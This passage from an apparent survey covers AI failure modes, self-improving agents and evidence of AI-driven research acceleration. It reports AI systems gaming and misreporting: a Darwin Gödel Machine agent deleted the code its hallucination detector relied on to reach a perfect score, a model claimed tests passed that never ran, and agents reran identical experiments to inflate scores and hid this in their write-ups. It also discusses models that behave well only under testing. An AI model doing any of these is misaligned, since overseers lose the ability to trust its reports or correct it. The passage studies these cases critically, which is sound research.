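### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They divided error into two parts:

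error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. Error-incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance, which is 0 percent for the first model and 100 percent for the second.

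Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves. If squared bias is 6 and variance is 4, error-incoherence is 40 percent. If a better model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, it is 67 percent, even though both squared bias and variance fell.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, software bugs to fix, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

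Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every task. Harder questions usually take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, because variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same.

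The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward a function's lowest point. In the larger models, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

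Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. An error in the objective stays the same however well a model learns it, so it could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Gao and colleagues' proxies contain errors of this kind. Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

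### Objections to the accident prediction

RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever made a mistake. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that such a model would still be safer, because its rare failures would not consistently serve a wrong goal. The reply is reasonable, but whether an optimizer concentrates probability on its preferred outcomes depends on its total error, not on what its failures look like. A system that reaches its target 999 times in 1,000 concentrates probability on that target even if its one failure is completely random.

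The two also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that it clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the small models trained to imitate an algorithm. Both are weak evidence about large language models. One of the study's authors later agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised version uses the term "error-incoherence" to distinguish this measure from other kinds of incoherence.

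The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but it may reveal little about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can make several answers look plausible, while a short one can do so for only one or two. Longer attempts would then vary more regardless of the model, and comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. A commenter on RobertM's post added that harder tasks cause more random mistakes. If bias doesn't grow as well, the share of error due to variance has to rise.

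Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves unpredictably, so a measure that counts variation as failure would misclassify it. This would be a problem for bluffing or negotiation, but not for questions with one right answer.

The best defense of the study in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would know how to reach that goal, so its failures should be consistent. For example, an agent in a video game learned to move right instead of going to the coin it was supposed to collect. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of misalignment, though the commenter who made the argument thought the study provided only extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

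The measurement could also miss a deceptive system. Sohl-Dickstein points out that consistently pursuing a hidden goal would count as bias. But a system that behaved well during tests and pursued its own goal only afterwards would show no such bias in its test answers.

### From short tasks to long-term goals

Researchers can repeat short tasks with known answers many times and measure the errors exactly. The results are good evidence about whether a proxy diverges from the real goal under optimization pressure, and whether a model repeats the same mistake. Long-term goals are harder to study because they often have no correct answer against which to measure bias.

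Different behavior can also serve the same goal, as when two drivers take different routes to the same airport. For software bugs, Hägele and colleagues scored the finished code, so different ways of reaching the same result counted as consistent. But for open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the text of the answers varied, which doesn't show whether the answers served different goals.

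Long tasks also give a system time to correct itself. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the task unless corrected, a system that corrects none of its mistakes succeeds 37 percent of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Short questions barely test this ability, and averaging many attempts can't make up for lacking it when actions are irreversible.

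A small bias can matter more over a long task than over a short one. Suppose each step has a random error with a variance of 1 and a drift of 0.1 in a fixed direction. After one step, squared bias is 0.01, so error-incoherence, the share of mean squared error due to variance, is 99 percent. If the random errors are independent, they partly cancel over many steps, while the drift keeps adding up. After 10,000 steps, variance is 10,000 and squared bias is a million, so error-incoherence is only 1 percent. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite trend, with error-incoherence rising over longer attempts, but their tasks were too short to show which pattern would hold over months of work.

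## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

In the experiments described so far, people did the optimizing. Researchers have also built AI systems that improve their own answers, code or training methods, and these can show whether one round of improvement helps the next. Judging this requires knowing not just whether the score rose, but also what the system could change, what stayed fixed (usually the model's weights, the grader or the computing power), and whether later rounds gained more because of earlier ones.

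Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the evaluator or the method of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

### Training on one's own best guesses

A model can also grade its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies models that train on the answers they already rate highest, a process the paper calls sharpening. This training can't create information that the model lacked, but it can still help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the paper's main example, the model rates an answer by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. This number is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the most probable answer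 can be intractable.

Sharpening with a KL penalty is exponential reweighting with the model's own confidence in place of utility. If the penalty has a strength of 1, the best sharpened model squares each answer's probability and then rescales. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and repeats the process using its latest version as the grader:

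| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After two rounds | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| After three rounds | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The training raises accuracy from 50 to 98 percent if answer A is correct, but cuts it from 30 percent to less than 2 if B is correct. The first round adds 16 percentage points to A's probability and the second adds 21, so a chart of these two rounds would look like accelerating self-improvement, although the model has learned no new facts. The third round adds 12 because A can gain at most 13 more. By the original model's ranking, always giving answer A amounts to one bit of optimizing power, regardless of the number of rounds.

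Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models and six sets of tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next piece of text at every step and can miss the most likely complete answer. For example, suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of starting with algebra, which leads equally often to two different answers, and a 40 percent chance of starting with a diagram, which always leads to a third. Greedy decoding starts with algebra and reaches an answer with a probability of 30 percent, even though the diagram's answer has a probability of 40 percent. Huang and colleagues also trained models on their selected answers and found that this could make such gains permanent. But the simpler of their two training methods works only if the original model gives good answers enough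 probability.

Confidence is useful for grading answers only when it correlates with correctness. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved accuracy less, and moved the text toward what the revising model would have written anyway. An earlier study they cite found that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore relies on an outside check, such as running the code or looking up a fact.

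### New abilities or fewer surprises?

Reinforcement learning with an outside check, such as the known answer to a math problem, supplies new information. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They usually test this by giving the original model and the trained one many attempts at each problem, and counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeds.

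Suppose the original model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it has a 99 percent chance of solving each one. After training, the model solves six of the problems 90 percent of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 5 to 54 percent, but even with 100 attempts per problem it solves only six of the ten.

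In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL*, where they trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks. Their trained model solved some problems that the original failed at however many attempts it had.

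The two findings are compatible if short training mostly makes the model more likely to produce successful answers it could already give, and longer training also builds new skills. But not finding an ability in the original model is weak evidence that it was absent, since a success that happens once in a million attempts will rarely turn up in a thousand. Whether training strengthens an old ability or adds a new one also matters less in practice than it seems, because raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in two takes about 19 bits of selection, and only the trained model would be useful to someone who needed an answer.

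Narrowing matters more when training is repeated. In the example above, the first round of training brings a gain but leaves four problems that the model never solves, so a second round would have no correct attempts at them to reward. Chen and colleagues list this loss of diversity among the characteristic failures of self-improvement loops.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

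The first agent was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Another model reads that agent's test logs and suggests a new feature, which the agent adds to its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The model's weights, the tests and the rules for managing the archive stay fixed.

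The archive keeps the search from always building on the best-scoring agent. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working versions already built from it. Under the formula in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is more likely to be selected. This helped in practice, because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

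After 80 rounds, the best agent's scores had more than doubled on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python software, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
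| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change gained 19 points on SWE-bench and leveled off early, while the full system gained 30. This comparison bears most directly on recursion, because it suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. It doesn't show that gains grew from one round to the next, which a self-sustaining acceleration would require. The archive mattered even more than self-modification, since a self-modifying agent without an archive gained only 3 points.

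Some of the measured gain was luck. The system chose its best Polyglot agent by its score on 50 tasks. That agent scored 38 percent on those tasks but 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0 and 14.2 percent). The apparent improvement was therefore nearly a third smaller on the whole benchmark, as one would expect when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

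The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent gained the ability to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, which is a form of best-of-*n* and uses more computing power per task. The improvements found on SWE-bench carried over well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. Those found on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini did little for other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Polyglot rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

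Later systems relax some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own score. An agent that solves 40 percent of tasks but has descendants that solve 55 percent would be a better starting point than one that solves 50 percent and has descendants that do no better. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, builds new tools for itself while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents, which go further by editing the procedure that produces their modifications, and credits them with gains across several domains. Hyperagents come closest to the strong kind of self-improvement described at the start.

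### A perfect score from removing the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a fault in the underlying model, Claude. When its input got very long, Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text without running the command. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the model copied these markers into its own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent scored the maximum of 2 points if it never imitated a call and always used real tools. The researchers hid the code that checked for imitation from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

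Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers the detector looked for. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer find them.

Selecting on the score alone would favor the cheating agent. This is the Goodhart effect in a system that can edit part of the code that measures its performance. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated less often when the checking code was hidden, but neither hiding it nor the instruction was enough to prevent cheating. People caught the problem by reading the code changes, which is feasible for two modifications but much harder for thousands.

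### Speeding up its own training

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only the code around the model improved. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that also sped up the training of the model it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each version, and a database stores promising versions for the models to build on. People choose the problem and supply the evaluators.

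AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the operation took up about 5 percent of training time, so even eliminating it would save only that much. Optimizing such operations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.

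The 1 percent saving creates only a weak feedback loop, because it helps the next AlphaEvolve only by leaving slightly more computing power for the next Gemini. The announcement gives no figure for that effect. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and matching one year of that progress would take about 109 separate savings of 1 percent. But Genewein and colleagues note that past efficiency gains came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so small savings could add up to a lot if AI systems kept finding them.

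AlphaEvolve is also evidence that self-improving systems can discover things they didn't already know. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. The outside evaluator makes such discoveries possible, as did the proof checker described earlier.

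The evaluator also limits what can be concluded from the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve in safety research to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Starting from a simple design, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best known one. But results on data held back from the search lagged behind the score it was optimizing, and people had to work out why before running it again. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported commercial uses, including a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models of forces between atoms, but none of these uses improves AlphaEvolve itself.

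Public contests to train small models quickly help show how deep AI-made improvements go. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a test on a standard set of small images in which two models achieved speedups of about 23 percent, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered training on smaller images at first but didn't try it. Anthropic's Fable did, and broke the record. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, Muon, a new method that humans invented for updating a network's weights, had cut training time by 21 percent in a similar contest for language models. The same post describes an AI system that beat the best human version of another program by more than 15 percent, using a strategy that experts called "similar to the current best humans, but executed better." These examples don't support a sharp line between human ideas and machine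 tuning.

### Can AI systems invent the next training method?

Speed contests have a clear score and a well-explored set of tricks. David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

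On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its approach made training much slower, and correcting for that and for gains outside the rules reduces the figure to 15 percent. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This applies best-of-*n* to pure noise. If scores vary randomly by one point from run to run, the best of 20 identical runs will look almost 1.9 points better than average. The models' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores, but Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned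 them only in passing.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial version of that method without crediting it. The difficulty is therefore both in coming up with ideas and in carrying them out.

The comparison is demanding because published methods are the ones that worked out of the many ideas researchers tried. Agents have beaten people on some narrower tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which several agents worked in parallel on using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The agents beat human experts in a limited comparison. An automatic test scored each method by how well the stronger model then performed. This kind of scoring suits agents because they can try many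 methods and find out which ones work. But the result covers only a problem for which people had already built a measure.

### Research without a score

Much research has no such measure. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional credits for GPUs.

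The agents handled the engineering well but did poor research. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticized arbitrary choices of data, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing that was nearly impossible to follow.

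The logs show where the work went wrong. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, and dropped it when the test failed. As a result, they ended up with their weakest idea. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers objected to the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

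Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Unlike the models in Epoch's test, their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One plausible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number and could do so by rerunning experiments, though the models and instructions also differed.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Developers could use that reviewer as a reward to train agents to do better, but only if it can recognize good research. Two bad papers don't show whether it can or whether it rejects everything.

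Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where results can be checked most reliably and weakest where a model must judge itself. If that pattern holds, AI would speed up the measurable parts of AI research first and leave the choice of direction to people. It is uncertain how long that division will last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, so a test of models from mid-2026 may already understate what agents can do.

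### Does safe behavior survive?

A system can get better at its task while getting worse in other ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this problem "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that changed their model weights, memories, tools or ways of organizing work, and found harmful changes in all four cases, even in agents built on the leading models of the time. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past work. Others introduced security holes when they created or reused tools.

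In one of their illustrations, a customer service agent remembers that refunds led to good ratings and starts giving refunds to people who never asked for one. The model's weights and target haven't changed, since it was always supposed to satisfy customers and ratings were always the measure. It has become better at raising ratings, and the difference between ratings and good service now costs the company money. An apparent change of goals can therefore be the more effective pursuit of an old proxy. The agent that removed its markers fits the same description.

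Safe behavior can also erode because nothing in the loop preserves it. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents for their coding, so a change that improved coding but weakened a safeguard would have counted as progress. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior in the agents they produced, but they warn that the loop could amplify problems over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. This risk resembles the one in the theorem about omitted features, except that coding skill and safety need not compete for the same resources.

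Small losses are easy to miss when they accumulate. Suppose an agent refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and each revision loses 2 percent of the remaining refusals. After 30 revisions, it refuses only 54 percent. Yet every revision would pass a safety test that compared it with the previous version and allowed a drop of 2 percentage points. If the test used the same limit but compared each version with the original, the second revision would fail.

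The agent must not be able to tamper with such a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. Their experiment supports enforcing that separation technically, since the agent that got the perfect score had explicit instructions to leave the markers alone.

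## Observations from AI companies and deployed systems

The cause of faster progress is much harder to identify inside an AI company than in an experiment, because nobody holds other factors fixed. METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic is the closest outside examination so far.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount,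 staff use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores of unreleased models.

The published evidence rests mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model places benchmarks and AI models on one scale, so it can estimate a model's score from whichever tests that model has taken. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the slopes. A rise of 10 points a year followed by a rise of 19 would give a ratio of 1.9, which is the ratio METR found. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the alternatives:

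| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the change look too large, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR allows for this uncertainty and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

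Adding the scores of recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at the model called Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. The internal models' scores don't fit that explanation.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of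 life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that on trust because the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies.

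### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

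In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

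On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document published a day earlier with the new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But because the announcement is largely a forecast, though by people with good data, it shouldn't count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

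### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

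How much eight times as much code speeds up research depends on whether code can replace other work. Economists often assume that output grows with the square root of the product of two inputs. If that holds for code and other work, and coding is half of a researcher's job, eight times the code multiplies output by about 2.8 when other work stays the same. Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers get done, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

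If research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output could only double even if coding took no time, because the researcher would gain only the half of the day now spent coding. The amount of useful code would also at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that code can replace some other work or that much of the new code adds little to the research.

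Staff surveys don't settle how much AI raises productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, mentioned earlier, was the median answer of 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what the question was or how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already judged that another Anthropic staff survey, in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. In the METR (2026) survey cited earlier, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but about three times in speed. The two can differ because someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working much faster, but the extra nine may not have been needed.

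Tests of specific skills are more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, with a goal and a measure that people set in advance. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. These figures depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

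Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a researcher who always followed the April model would do better 42 percent of the time. The trend is encouraging for automation, but the results don't yet support letting models make these decisions.

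### A faster pace and a loop that sustains itself

Suppose AI help raises a company's progress from 1 unit a year to 2. If the pace then stays at 2, AI has raised it once. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the progress itself would push the pace to 3 and then 5, even with the same number of people and chips. Anthropic did not hold either number fixed. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the faster pace, but that doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The earlier calibration, which put the loop at 9 percent per index point when 15 percent was needed, addresses that question more directly, though its inputs are weak.

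A high share of AI-written code is even weaker evidence of such a loop. If people used to spend a fifth of their time writing code and AI now does all of it, that alone makes them 1.25 times as productive. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgment, because each person can direct far more work. This doesn't follow, because the human share of the work still limits the pace. If people still do 5 percent of the work, research can become at most 20 times as fast. The pace then stops rising unless AI also takes over some of the judgment or each human decision produces ever more progress.

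Cotra estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labor to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled, because the total went from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labor, so tripling them takes nine times the labor. Cotra widens this to a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in the speed-up, then raises the estimate to roughly 10 because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

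The agreement between these last two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports have been unreliable. The calculation also assumes that extra labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, no speed-up of the researchers would have been enough to produce the extra progress, which must have come from something else, such as a method that needs fewer experiments. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published data show only one rise in pace, which isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

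Public data show that AI progress can speed up for reasons other than recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. Three of the measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two separate straight lines fit best. If capability is the exponential of the index, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model, a straight line means steady percentage growth, and two lines mean that the growth rate rose once. A self-sustaining loop would keep bending the line upward, though a short stretch of such a curve could easily look straight.

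More recently, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and also above the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. These two scores hint that the rate of improvement has increased, but it will take several more models to measure any new rate.

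### The skeptics' reading

Skeptics can accept nearly all of these numbers and still doubt that AI research is accelerating rapidly. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and to 1.1 under some methods of analysis. The speedup may also be limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which are the easiest for companies to train their models on. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR itself raised this possibility, since "messy" work might not have sped up as much.

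Tests also become less precise when models solve nearly everything in them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact. This is a good objection, but a test that models have nearly mastered can also hide further gains.

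Anthropic says that the time horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven, and illustrates this with three Claude models, which managed tasks of 4 minutes in March 2024, about 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Those figures amount to about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second, so the examples show growth slowing down rather than speeding up. The trend may well be right even so, since it draws on more than these three models.

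Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, but that most of those who saw the private data concluded the pace had about doubled. This is a reason not to dismiss the result as what they wanted to find. The evidence for a faster pace on well-specified tasks is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker because it rests on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

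### Shortcuts and unauthorized access

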